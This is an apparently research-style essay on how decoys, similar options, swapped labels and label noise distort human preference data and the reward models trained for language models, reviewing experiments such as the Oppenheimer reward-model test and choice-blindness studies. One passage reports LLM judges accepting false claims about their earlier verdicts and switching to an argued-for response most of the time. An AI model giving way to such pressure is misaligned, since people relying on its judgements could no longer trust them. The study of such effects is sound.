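Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that a decoy can't work if people fail to see that the target beats it, or if they already have a strong preference between the two main options. They added that people may weigh the attributes differently from one another, or may strongly like or dislike the decoy.

This is a fair criticism of some of the 19 studies. When 13% of people choose the decoy hotel room, many of them evidently didn't see it as inferior. But almost nobody chose the decoy gamble when the chances appeared as discs, and the decoy still had no effect. Trendl and colleagues also designed their film experiment to meet these conditions.

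The tally from the 2025 experiments suggests that some of the realistic decoys had a different problem. In two of the studies by Frederick and colleagues, people chose between an apple and an orange, and the decoy was a mouldy orange or a bruised apple. Almost nobody chose the decoy, and the target's share barely changed. But a mouldy orange is obviously worse than a fresh orange and just as obviously worse than a fresh apple, so it gives the fresh orange no advantage. The same may be true of jellybeans that taste of dirt or ear wax. This can't fully explain why realistic decoys failed, because the gambles had the same prizes and chances in both formats, yet the decoy worked only when they were presented as numbers.

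Decoys can have a strong effect when the options are pictures that show an amount. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, asked about 1,500 people to choose between photographs of a big and a small bottle of olive oil. Both bottles were full, and the big one cost more. The decoy was a bottle of the same size and price as the target but with less oil in it. A partly filled big bottle raised the share of people choosing the full big bottle from 42.5% to 69.9%, and a partly filled small one raised the full small bottle's share from 57.5% to 80.1%. The effect persisted when the experimenters placed the decoy away from the target.

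Brendl and colleagues argue that a decoy's effect depends on whether people can perceive an attribute as a magnitude. People can see that one bottle holds twice as much as another, but they can't compare a green bottle with a red one in this way. When the options differed in qualities like colour, the decoy reduced the target's share of choices, possibly because people group the target with the decoy and think less of both.

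Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, also found the effect with bar graphs, a small step beyond tables of numbers. They asked about 2,000 people to choose among three products, with the attributes shown as numbers or as bar graphs. They also varied the layout and order of the options, making 24 versions in all, and found a significant effect in 23. On average, people chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor. That is about 0.4 in log odds, three times the position term that the gap in HelpSteer2-Preference implies.

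The effect was weaker with graphs than with numbers, and weaker when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy. The influence of position fits the easy-comparison explanation, since people can more readily compare neighbouring options. But a bar graph still shows two separate amounts, so these results show that the effect is reliable with that kind of material and do not overturn the findings with films, flavours and descriptions.

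The evidence from real purchases is weak. Kato and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on pixivFANBOX, a Japanese site where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. They emailed thousands of artists who offered two plans and encouraged them to add a more expensive third plan with no extra benefits. Only 4.4% added one, compared with 0.9% of artists who got no email.

Sales rose clearly only among artists whose previous sales were in the middle half. The paper reports a 5.7% gain, but this misreads a coefficient of 5.75 on a logarithmic scale, which taken literally would mean that sales grew about 300-fold. Such an extreme estimate probably reflects how few artists followed the advice. The gain also came from more subscribers rather than higher spending per subscriber, whereas a decoy that moved existing customers to the more expensive of two plans should have raised spending per subscriber.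 The experiment therefore provides no reliable estimate of the effect's size and very little evidence about whether it exists.

### Decoys made of text

Language model responses don't come with separate scores for accuracy and clarity, so, based on the evidence from orange juice, restaurants and films, a third response should usually have little effect on the choice between the other two. But annotators can see some differences in amount, such as when one response is twice as long as another or has more items in a list. If Brendl and colleagues are right, decoys that differ on those features are the most likely to affect the choice.

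A near-copy of one response is the other likely case. Suppose an annotator is torn between the brief and the complete explanations of why the sky is blue, and a third response is the brief one without its most helpful sentence. She can see at once that the original is better than the copy, but the copy and the complete explanation remain hard to compare. This is the condition that the 2025 experiments point to.

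A copy of the brief answer with a glaring factual error probably wouldn't work as a decoy, because the complete answer would beat the copy just as easily. It might even hurt the original, since an annotator who reads in one brief answer that the sky is green may trust the other brief answer less, much as the watery Kool-Aid seems to have put people off grape.

Frederick and colleagues tested short verbal descriptions and found no decoy effect when the descriptions had no numbers. Brendl and colleagues tested amounts shown in pictures. Neither group gave people two full-length passages and a damaged copy of one, so the prediction about near-copies rests on experiments with shapes and beer. The prediction also assumes that the annotator notices the missing sentence, which is harder in a 1,700-character response than noticing a difference in a two-column table.

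A near-copy can distort a reward model even if annotators never see more than two responses at a time. Huber and colleagues pointed out that no single scale can represent a decoy. If the target always beats the decoy, their scores must be infinitely far apart, yet the decoy sometimes beats the competitor, so the gap between those two scores must be finite. The problem is milder when the target usually, but not always, beats the decoy.

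Suppose the annotator picks the brief and complete answers equally often. She picks the brief answer over its damaged copy 95% of the time, because the damage is obvious, but picks the complete answer over that copy only 70% of the time. If she judges each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict she will choose the brief answer over the complete one 60% of the time instead of 50%. The brief answer gets a higher score because it beats the copy more often, even though the copy never changed her choice between the two.

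## Choosing among more than two responses

When annotators see only two responses at a time, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, there is no third response on the screen to act as a decoy. Many tasks show more than two. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine responses at once to collect comparisons faster.

Recent datasets use both formats. The chatbot users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* saw two answers side by side. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 3,603 people in five countries to pick the best of four responses, collecting 233,319 choices. They note that annotators usually see at most four. The Indonesian annotators in *IndoPref* (2025) rated five responses and then picked a favourite. For *Cheems* (2025), a Chinese dataset, annotators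 scored every response, compared those with equal scores, and combined the results into a full ranking.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also asked about 1,000 people to rank four responses to each prompt. It used the rankings to propose changes to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), asked people to rank three responses and divided each ranking into pairs. None of these examples shows how the largest developers now collect the comparisons that train their reward models.

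### From a ranking to pairs

When the InstructGPT researchers split their rankings into pairs and shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because the same response appeared in several closely related pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together and averaging the losses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that averaging keeps prompts with many responses from dominating. Without it, a ranking of nine responses (36 pairs) would count six times as much as a ranking of four (6 pairs).

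Even after averaging, these pairs differ from ordinary pairwise comparisons, because a contractor who ranked A above B may have had seven other responses in view. The training formula uses only the scores of A and B. If one of the other seven responses changed how she ordered A and B, the reward model will learn that order as if it depended on A and B alone.

### Dog, cat and feline

Even without decoys, a third option can produce a similarity effect, where it takes choices mainly from the option it resembles. The economist Gérard Debreu used this effect to object to Luce's choice rule in 1960, and Tversky built a theory of choice around it in 1972.

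Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give the example of a chatbot that guesses a person's favourite pet. Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. The possible answers are "dog", "cat" and "feline", and cat lovers don't care whether the chatbot says "cat" or "feline". A logit model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options, gives all three answers the same score.

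| Options | Model | Dog | Cat | Feline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat | Logit | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| | Cat and feline equivalent | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Dog, cat, feline | Logit | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| | Cat and feline equivalent | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The logit model predicts that adding a synonym for "cat" will lead some people who would have chosen "dog" to choose "cat" or its synonym instead. This is because the model assumes IIA, which keeps the ratio of "dog" to "cat" at 1 to 1. In the more realistic model, the ratio rises to 2 to 1.

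Neither group violates IIA on its own, because dog lovers always choose "dog" and cat lovers never do. The violation appears only in their pooled choices, much as Condorcet's cycle appears among voters who are each consistent. A single annotator can produce the same pattern if her taste varies, for example if she wants a brief answer on some days and a complete one on others.

### The Oppenheimer experiment

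Xu and colleagues then tested how this affects a reward model. They used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and sampled answers from GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and GPT-4, which tended to add information. In one training set, each of the 800 queries contained one answer from each model. In the other, each query contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers.

GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. For 30% of the choices, the researchers told it to imagine wanting a concise answer, and for the other 70%, to imagine wanting to learn more. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both training sets.

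When trained on pairs, the reward model almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher, and it predicted about 70% of choices in a test set of pairs. When trained on sets of four, it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher, and its accuracy fell below 50%.

The arithmetic is simple if we assume that answers from the same model are equally good. In the sets of four, the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30% of the choices, and the three GPT-4 answers share the other 70%, or about 23% each. The logit model has one score per answer, so the only way to reproduce these shares is to give the GPT-3.5 answer the highest score:

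score(GPT-3.5) − score(GPT-4) = ln(30 / 23.3) = 0.25

A gap of 0.25 predicts that annotators choosing between one answer of each kind will pick the GPT-3.5 answer 56% of the time. The correct figure is 30%.

The annotators' choices were reasonable, since someone who wants information and sees three informative answers has to pick one of them. The error comes from the fitted model, which treats the two informative answers that weren't picked as having lost to the third, just as the concise answer did. Because the annotators were simulated, the experiment is good evidence about the model but no evidence about how real people would divide their choices.

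The paper's own explanation contains a slip. It describes an annotator who picks the concise answer from a pair 2/5 of the time, and states that under IIA, adding two more answers of the informative kind would raise this to 2/3. Adding them would lower it to 2/11, because the odds of picking the concise answer would fall from 2:3 to 2:9. A logit model would predict 2/3 for a pair if it were fitted to an annotator who picked the concise answer from a set of four 2/5 of the time.

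### When the fit picks the wrong winner

In a query like this, the fitted model favours whichever kind of answer has a share of the choices larger than its share of the answers shown. GPT-3.5 produced 25% of the answers shown and received 30% of the choices. With eight similar answers and one different one, the different one would need only a little over 11% of the choices to be favoured.

This also explains why pairs are safer. If a pair contains one answer of each kind, each kind fills half the places, so the majority's favourite gets the higher score. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw is not pronounced when developers fit a reward model to ordinary pairs and then train a language model to score well on it.

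With larger sets, a good language model can make the problem worse. In the simulations, 60% of people preferred the first of two kinds of message, and the language model already wrote that kind 80% of the time. In sets of four that contained both kinds, the first kind made up an average of 66% of the messages but received only 60% of the choices, so it got the lower score. Training then pushed the model towards almost always writing the second kind, which only 40% of people preferred. If the model had started out writing both kinds equally often, the first kind would have got the higher score. The simulations somewhat exaggerate the effect of training, because the penalty for moving away from the original model becomes relatively weaker as the dataset grows.

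Lopsided sets are common. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 21 language models for sets of four responses to everyday prompts and found that 60% to 80% of the sets contained no response reflecting traditional values, or none reflecting survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security). When such a response does appear, the other three will often resemble each other, as they did in the case of GPT-3.5's answer. For their own dataset, they had a model write three deliberately different responses at once and added an ordinary one. They did this to learn about a wider range of preferences, but it should also produce fewer near-duplicates.

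### Which pairs to keep

Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting a choice from a larger set into pairs might be more robust, but they did not test this. Whether splitting helps depends on which pairs the developer keeps. The table shows the pairs that 100 annotators would produce from the Oppenheimer queries if 70 rank all three GPT-4 answers above the GPT-3.5 answer and 30 rank all three below it. The table leaves out pairs of two GPT-4 answers.

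| Data collected | Pairs that favour GPT-4 | Pairs that favour GPT-3.5 | Share for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers shown | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Four ranked, all pairs kept | 210 | 90 | 70% |
| Four ranked, only best against worst | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Best of four picked, winner against each of the others | 70 | 90 | 44% |

A full ranking, as in InstructGPT, gives the right answer, but recording only the winner gives the same wrong figure as the logit fit, 56% for GPT-3.5. An annotator who picks the GPT-3.5 answer produces three pairs in its favour, while one who picks a GPT-4 answer produces only one pair against GPT-3.5, because the other two pairs compare GPT-4 answers with each other.

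This matters for datasets that match one accepted response with several rejected ones. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) gets 5,386 pairs from 2,243 prompts, usually by matching one accepted response with two or three rejected ones. An expert wrote the accepted response in 91% of these pairs, so a minority style winning is less of a risk than the model learning whatever distinguishes experts' writing from a language model's.

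Tang and Feng (2025) argue in *Beyond Pairwise* that splitting the data discards information and can distort preferences, so they train language models directly on the choice of a best response or a top few. One of their methods for single choices uses the logit formula, so it would fail on the Oppenheimer queries. Their other method penalises the model for each rejected response that it scores above the chosen one. It would also fail, since 100 annotators produce 90 penalties if the model scores GPT-4's answers higher and only 70 if it scores GPT-3.5's higher. Their methods still beat competing ones on two standard benchmarks with three small open models, so the flaw does not necessarily prevent good results on ordinary data, in which responses may not form such clear groups.

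### Near-copies in ordinary pairs

Comparing responses in pairs doesn't completely avoid the problem either, since adding a damaged copy of a response can raise the original's score. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that undamaged near-duplicates can change the fitted scores too. When every pair counts equally, the standard fit ranks responses by their average win rate, and a duplicate changes the opponents included in that average.

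Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 57.5%, so A gets the highest score. If a near-copy of C is added, A still wins 60%, but B rises to 63.3% because it also beats the copy 75% of the time. B now gets the highest score, even though 60% of annotators still prefer A to B.

This example depends on disagreement or varying tastes. If one annotator followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, enough comparisons would recover her scores with or without the copy. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In a test with one prompt and language models as annotators, adding copies changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones.

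Some training methods are much more sensitive to near-copies. Inclusive learning has no separate reward model and uses the language model's own probability of writing a message as that message's score. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of people prefer a kind of message that the model can phrase in 10 ways. The trained model writes this kind 60% of the time if the other kind can also be phrased in 10 ways, but only 13% of the time if the other kind can be phrased in 100, even though the annotators compared only pairs. This happens because the method fits the odds of 3 to 2 to individual messages, so the 10 preferred messages have a total weight of 30 and the 100 others have a total weight of 200. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since there are more ways to phrase them.

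### Scores that depend on the other options

Instead of removing near-copies, a developer could use a model in which an option's score depends on what else is on offer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, build such a model from a decomposition that dates from 1985. The score of A in a set S is

u(A in S) = v(A) + sum of v(A; B) + sum of v(A; B, C) + …

Here v(A) is A's score without context. The term v(A; B) is the change in A's score when B is present, and v(A; B, C) is the further change when B and C are both present. The sums run over all the other options in the set, then over all pairs of them, and so on. The logit formula turns the totals into choice probabilities. If every term after the first is zero, the model is an ordinary logit and satisfies IIA.

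Each context effect changes the scores in a different way. A decoy D raises the score of its target, so v(target; D) is positive. Similar options lower each other's scores. The compromise effect adds a positive term to the score of a middle option when both extremes are present.

For the pets, setting v(cat; feline) and v(feline; cat) to −0.69 and everything else to zero halves the weights of "cat" and "feline" and gives the correct shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. With three equivalent GPT-4 answers, the same pairwise terms would halve each answer's weight twice, to a quarter, when it should be a third. Adding a term of +0.29 for the presence of both other answers corrects this, so terms beyond the pairwise ones can matter.

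With only two responses, the log odds of choosing A over B are v(A) − v(B) + v(A; B) − v(B; A). The last two terms can produce cycles, so this formula generalizes the hybrid model from Huang and colleagues, which adds a circular term to a difference in scores.

The model's drawback is the amount of data it needs. With four options, each option has eight terms, for a total of 32, and each extra option more than doubles that total. To show that the model can recover known effects, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used invented market shares for Pepsi, Coke, 7-Up and Sprite, and generated 2,000 choices for each of the 11 possible sets of two or more. The fitted model correctly showed that Pepsi's presence makes Coke less attractive relative to 7-Up. But even with this much data, researchers can't estimate every term separately, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the choices unchanged.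 They can estimate how a third option changes the difference between two others' scores if they have choices from sets with and without the third option.

DeepHalo can also describe options by their features, so what it learns about one hotel carries over to similar ones. On 275,609 hotel searches, it assigned people's actual choices about 5% more probability on average than the best model without context terms. On 81,086 journeys in London, the gain was about 4%. In another travel dataset, a version with terms for up to two other options predicted choices almost as well as one with terms for any number. None of the data involved text from language models.

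Text is harder because responses rarely recur from one prompt to the next, so the model would have to learn from general features such as length and similarity. A developer who always shows the same four responses to a prompt also never learns how annotators would choose between two of them if only those two were shown.

A similarity term doesn't show that any annotator is inconsistent, because pooling the choices of consistent annotators can also produce such a term. A decoy term large enough to violate regularity would be stronger evidence of inconsistency.

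### The missing decoy experiment

One search of arXiv found no experiment that adds a decoy to the language-model responses human annotators choose among, though there may be one elsewhere. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted the design that Huber and colleagues used for consumer goods, but it tested language models rather than people.

A fairly small experiment would fill the gap. For each of 40 prompts, researchers would need two good responses that divide annotators about evenly, such as a brief answer A and a complete answer B. They would then make a damaged copy of each by deleting its most helpful sentence. Each annotator would see A, B and one of the two copies, in random positions, and pick the best. Half of the annotators would see the copy of A and the other half the copy of B, with the halves redrawn for each prompt.

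The analysis compares how often each group chooses A over B, leaving out people who choose the copy. If a copy acts as a decoy, the group that sees A's copy should choose A more often than the group that sees B's copy. If a copy mainly takes choices from the response it resembles, the group that sees A's copy should choose A less often. Both groups see three responses, so the number of options can't explain a difference.

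If the effect is as large as it was with the star-like shapes, A would get 53.7% of these choices when its own copy is also shown and 46.3% when B's copy is shown instead. About 710 usable choices in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Forty annotators who each judged all 40 prompts would provide 800 choices per condition, which leaves some room for those lost when annotators choose the copy.

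A separate group of annotators should compare each copy with both originals in pairs. A null result would mean little if annotators failed to notice the missing sentence, or if the copy of A lost to B as obviously as it lost to A.

To test for a violation of regularity, the researchers would also have to show A and B alone and check whether adding the copy raised A's share of all choices. To detect a rise from 50% to 53.7%, they would need about 2,900 choices in each condition, even if nobody chose the copy.

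The smaller experiment would measure the average effect across annotators. Measuring an effect of that size in one person would take more than 1,400 choices from that person, but the researchers could still check whether annotators differ by more than chance would produce.

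## Swapped choices and the damage done by wrong labels

A decoy or a change of sides can influence a choice while a person is making it. Psychologists have also swapped the choice afterwards to see whether people notice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had picked it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

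Two participants saw through a badly performed trick. The other 118 noticed 46 of their 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting every swap they might have identified in the interview afterwards raises the figure to at most 26%. When participants missed a swap, they usually explained a choice they hadn't made, which Johansson and colleagues called choice blindness. Some explanations fitted only the face in the participant's hand, while others fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding the picture of a solemn woman said she had chosen her for her smile. Participants noticed no more swaps when the two faces looked less alike. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap.

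People who say nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to choose between photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After learning about the trick, they picked out 84% of the swapped pairs from a sheet of all the pairs, with few false alarms. Ten people had never objected, and nine of them said they had taken the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment. Pupils also widened more after a swap than after an ordinary picture, even when the person didn't mention the swap. Some people may have identified swapped pairs afterwards by working out which pictures they would never have chosen, but they could do that only if their preferences had lasted.

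### Swapped chatbot responses

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same thing with text. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic. After ten of the choices, workers saw a new page with one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. Four of those ten pages showed the response the worker had rejected. The pages had no A or B label and didn't show the other response.

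The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% passed without an objection, and 39 of the 50 workers never objected at all. The justifications fell into four groups:

| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says this is not the response the worker chose | 18 | 9.0% |
| Fits the response the worker chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fits the response on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to trace to either | 71 | 35.5% |

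One worker chose an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be linked with the name Lucifer. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The worker praised this other response as specific and accurate.

Language models did the first sorting. Two models decided whether each justification mentioned a swap and agreed every time, which is unsurprising for such a simple task. Matching a justification to one of the two responses is harder. Four models did this, and a manual check changed three cases. Three more models then re-examined the justifications that seemed to fit the page and reclassified 13. The split between the second and third groups is therefore less certain than the count of objections. Wu acknowledges that having people check a sample would help.

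If the sorting is roughly right, clear cases of people defending the wrong response are a minority. Of the 111 justifications that contained no objection and that the raters could trace to a response, 62% fitted the original choice. Nine workers who never objected also described the swaps in a final questionnaire.

Wu also tested 15 LLM judges by telling each one that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Each judge could check its first answer, which was still in the conversation. When that answer contained no reasoning, four of the models accepted the false claim much more often, and DeepSeek-R1 went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Reporting the choice correctly but arguing for the other response had a far larger effect, with the median model switching to that response 91% of the time. In ordinary use nobody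 argues with an LLM judge after its verdict, and the best current models are much stronger than these.

### Whether the original choices were arbitrary

An annotator could fail to notice a swap and still make the same choice every time she saw the pair. To report the swap, she has to remember which of two unfamiliar texts she picked, trust her memory over the screen, and be willing to complain. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists signs of a genuine preference, such as lasting over time, but noticing a swap isn't one of them. Retest agreement directly measures whether annotators repeat their choices, and Wu leaves it to future work.

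An experiment with faces comes closer to answering the question. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, had 32 people in Singapore type their reasons, and they noticed 17% of the swaps. The participants then rated every face separately, and 25 of them did so again about two weeks later. The figures are for those 25, in standard deviations:

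| | Lead of the chosen face, same day | Lead about two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Choice explained, no swap | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Choice explained after a swap | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The swap weakened the preference on the day, but the effect had gone two weeks later. Even on the day, people rated the face they had actually chosen above the one they had just defended. If their choices had been arbitrary and they had come to like whichever face they thought they had picked, they should have rated the defended face higher. Wu cites *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) as evidence that swapped preferences carry over into later choices, but the Singapore ratings suggest that the change may not last. Tastes in faces may also be more stable than judgements of chatbot responses.

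The online workers' choices weren't all arbitrary either. They agreed with the dataset's original labels in 56.1% of 1,000 choices, a rate that random picking would almost never reach. The rate is still low, which suggests that many of the pairs were close.

The 91% is also not an error rate for training labels. An ordinary annotation system stores the choice when the annotator clicks, and in this experiment the swap came after the click, so the stored label would have been correct. Wu points out that annotators who notice a swap but keep quiet leave the same corrupted label as those who don't notice, but this applies only if something has corrupted the label. Software errors can corrupt labels. After a scoring bug was found in UltraFeedback, the corrected ratings favoured a different response in nearly half of all examples, although those ratings came from a language model and not from human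 annotators.

The layout probably matters too. Wu acknowledges that professional annotation tools often keep both responses on the screen, so a worker could compare them. Having to write a justification could make people more alert or lead them to write something plausible regardless of what they think.

In the experiment, justifications for swapped choices were about as long as those for unswapped choices and took about as much time to write. A fluent explanation, of the kind that HelpSteer3-Preference collects, is therefore weak evidence that the annotator chose for the reason she gave, or even that the stored choice is the one she made.

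### Reward models trained on reversed labels

Wu measured how much wrong labels harm reward models by reversing some labels on purpose. Wu took the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. The two reward models trained on this data, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), then scored 8,552 test pairs with unaltered labels.

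Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. The reward margin is the average score of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Accuracy reached chance only at 50%. The margin shrank much sooner, halving with 16.3% of labels reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma, according to a curve fitted to the results.

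This difference follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose annotators pick A over B with probability *p*, and a share ε of labels get reversed at random. The label then favours A with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If *p* is 73% and ε is 30%, the result is 59%. A still wins more often than B, so a model that fits these labels ranks A first, but the score gap falls from 1 to 0.37. The smaller gap reduces the margin but not the accuracy, which depends only on which score is higher. A model that fitted the labels perfectly would lose half its margin once ε reached 25%, if not sooner. Gemma's figure of 32.6% must therefore depend partly on how the network trains or on the shape of the fitted curve.

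When margins are smaller, small errors in training can reverse the order of a pair. The smaller margins do no harm by themselves, since halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. DeBERTa trained with 10% of labels reversed ordered 11.3% of test pairs differently from DeBERTa trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Two models trained on the same clean labels from different random starts would also disagree on some pairs, so the reversed labels don't account for all of the difference.

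The correlation between a response's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were reversed. A developer could detect the corruption by comparing a model with one trained on clean labels. This method detected 10% corruption in 64% of comparisons and 20% corruption every time. But developers seldom have a version of the data they know is clean.

### Reversed labels on close pairs

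Wu then reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest reward margins (clear pairs) or those with the smallest (close pairs). Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the margin in both models, while reversing the clear pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa's order changed on 40% of test pairs after the close-pair reversals, compared with 23% after the clear-pair reversals and 20% after random ones.

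The usual training loss explains part of this. A correct label produces a gradient of size 0.5 when the two scores are tied, but only 0.05 when they are already three apart in the right order. Once a model has learned the clear pairs, most of the remaining training signal comes from the close ones. But a reversed label on a pair with a gap of three produces a gradient of size 0.95 in the wrong direction, so reversing clear pairs should also do a lot of harm.

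The close pairs also can't have been true ties. If annotators choose each response half the time, reversing their labels keeps the split at 50–50 and does no harm on average. The margin measures how close a reward model's scores are, and close scores could include pairs on which people have a clear preference that is hard for the model to learn. The result comes from one dataset and one corruption rate, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

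If this finding holds, it matters for context effects because they cause errors mostly on close pairs, where reversed labels did the most damage. A position term of 0.13, the estimate from HelpSteer2-Preference, adds 3.2 percentage points to the favoured response's share when the two responses are tied but only 0.6 points when they differ by three.

Wrong labels can also all err in the same direction. Every reversed label on a close pair favoured the wrong response, so extra data couldn't cancel the errors out. A context effect can have the same result if it favours a feature of the text. For example, background contrast could lead annotators to favour longer responses, and a reward model trained on those choices would learn to reward length. A position effect is less harmful if the order of the responses is random.

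But context effects change far fewer labels than this corruption did. The experiment reversed every close label, while a position term of 0.13 changes about 3 in 100 of them. Even a decoy effect of 0.4 in log odds, as in the studies with numbers and bar graphs, would change only about 10 in 100.

Errors can also fall mainly on close pairs without doing much harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley-Terry model, which makes most of its errors on close pairs. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from their noiseless versions, yet the scaling trend was the same. Noisy labels probably require more comparisons, however. In that simulation, the better response in every pair was still more likely to win, so the errors could average out.

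### Picking the best of many responses

Developers use a reward model's scores to select a language model's outputs or to train it. Wu tested selection with best-of-N. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, each reward model scored between 1 and 64 of them, and a reward model trained on unaltered labels graded the top-scoring response. Selecting with a reward model trained on clean labels raised the grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% corruption the selected responses were no better than random ones.

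The result at 50% was inevitable, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they chose from more responses, which Wu calls an illusion of optimization. This was also inevitable, because adding candidates can't lower the highest score, even if the scores are random. A rising reward is therefore no evidence that the selected responses are improving. No person judged the selected responses, so the test measures how far each corrupted model departs from the clean one, and the clean model may itself have learned some of the annotators' bad habits.

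### How many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate

Earlier experiments seem more reassuring. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed randomly chosen labels in four datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance holds up until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. With 30% reversed, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy.

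Those percentages overstate how well the models held up, because guessing already gives an accuracy of 50%. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, keeping 78.9% of it leaves 55%, only five points above chance. Shen and colleagues also found that predictions moved closer to 50% as labels became noisier, much as Wu found with the margin. They saw an advantage in this, because the original models had been overconfident on UltraFeedback, and the gap between confidence and accuracy there fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

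*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found a gradual decline. When random labels replaced half of the originals, the average score on RewardBench fell from 0.843 to 0.757. A random label is right about half the time, so this is roughly like reversing a quarter of the labels.

Accuracy can understate or overstate the damage that wrong labels do to a language model's responses. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, reversed labels according to features such as length, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On one Anthropic dataset, reversing 10% of the labels lowered a small model's accuracy from 98.9% to 93.5%, but the rate at which its responses beat those of the model before DPO fell from 87% to 34%. On UltraFeedback, reversing 40% lowered accuracy from 68% to 52%, but the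 win rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

Deliberate reversals add to the wrong labels already in a dataset, and nobody knows how many of those there are. For HH-RLHF, Wu suggests 10% to 15%, based on 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. If both groups erred independently and equally often, that agreement would imply about 25%. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate 39% for HH-RLHF and 3.6% for HelpSteer, the first dataset in NVIDIA's series. They used software that flags suspicious labels, so their HH-RLHF figure may include many legitimate differences of opinion.

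### Training that allows for wrong labels

Xu and colleagues build the possibility of a reversed label into the penalty. If *p* is the model's probability for the recorded choice, and ε is the chance that something reversed the label, the penalty is

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

Suppose the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 5%. The ordinary penalty is 3.0, but with ε at 20% it is 1.5, so a label that contradicts a confident model has less influence. A small model estimates ε separately for each pair from the responses' lengths, how predictable their wording is, and the scores the language model implies for them.

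Xu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this penalty leads to the same result as clean labels if ε is correct for each pair. They also prove that training can find ε if *p* is already correct. In practice, both ε and *p* start out wrong, and the choices alone can't separate them. If 60% of the labels favor A, annotators might prefer A 60% of the time with no labels reversed, or 70% of the time with a quarter of the labels reversed. Distinguishing these cases requires assuming that reversals depend on the chosen features in a particular way.

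When the assumption holds, the method is much more accurate than ordinary DPO. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels reversed, it reached 70.8% accuracy with the small model, compared with 51.9% for DPO, and 78.9% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 65.0%. But the reversals came from the same type of formula that the method uses to estimate them, although the method had only the length features. The method also can't represent a position effect, because its features are designed to stay the same when the two responses swap places.

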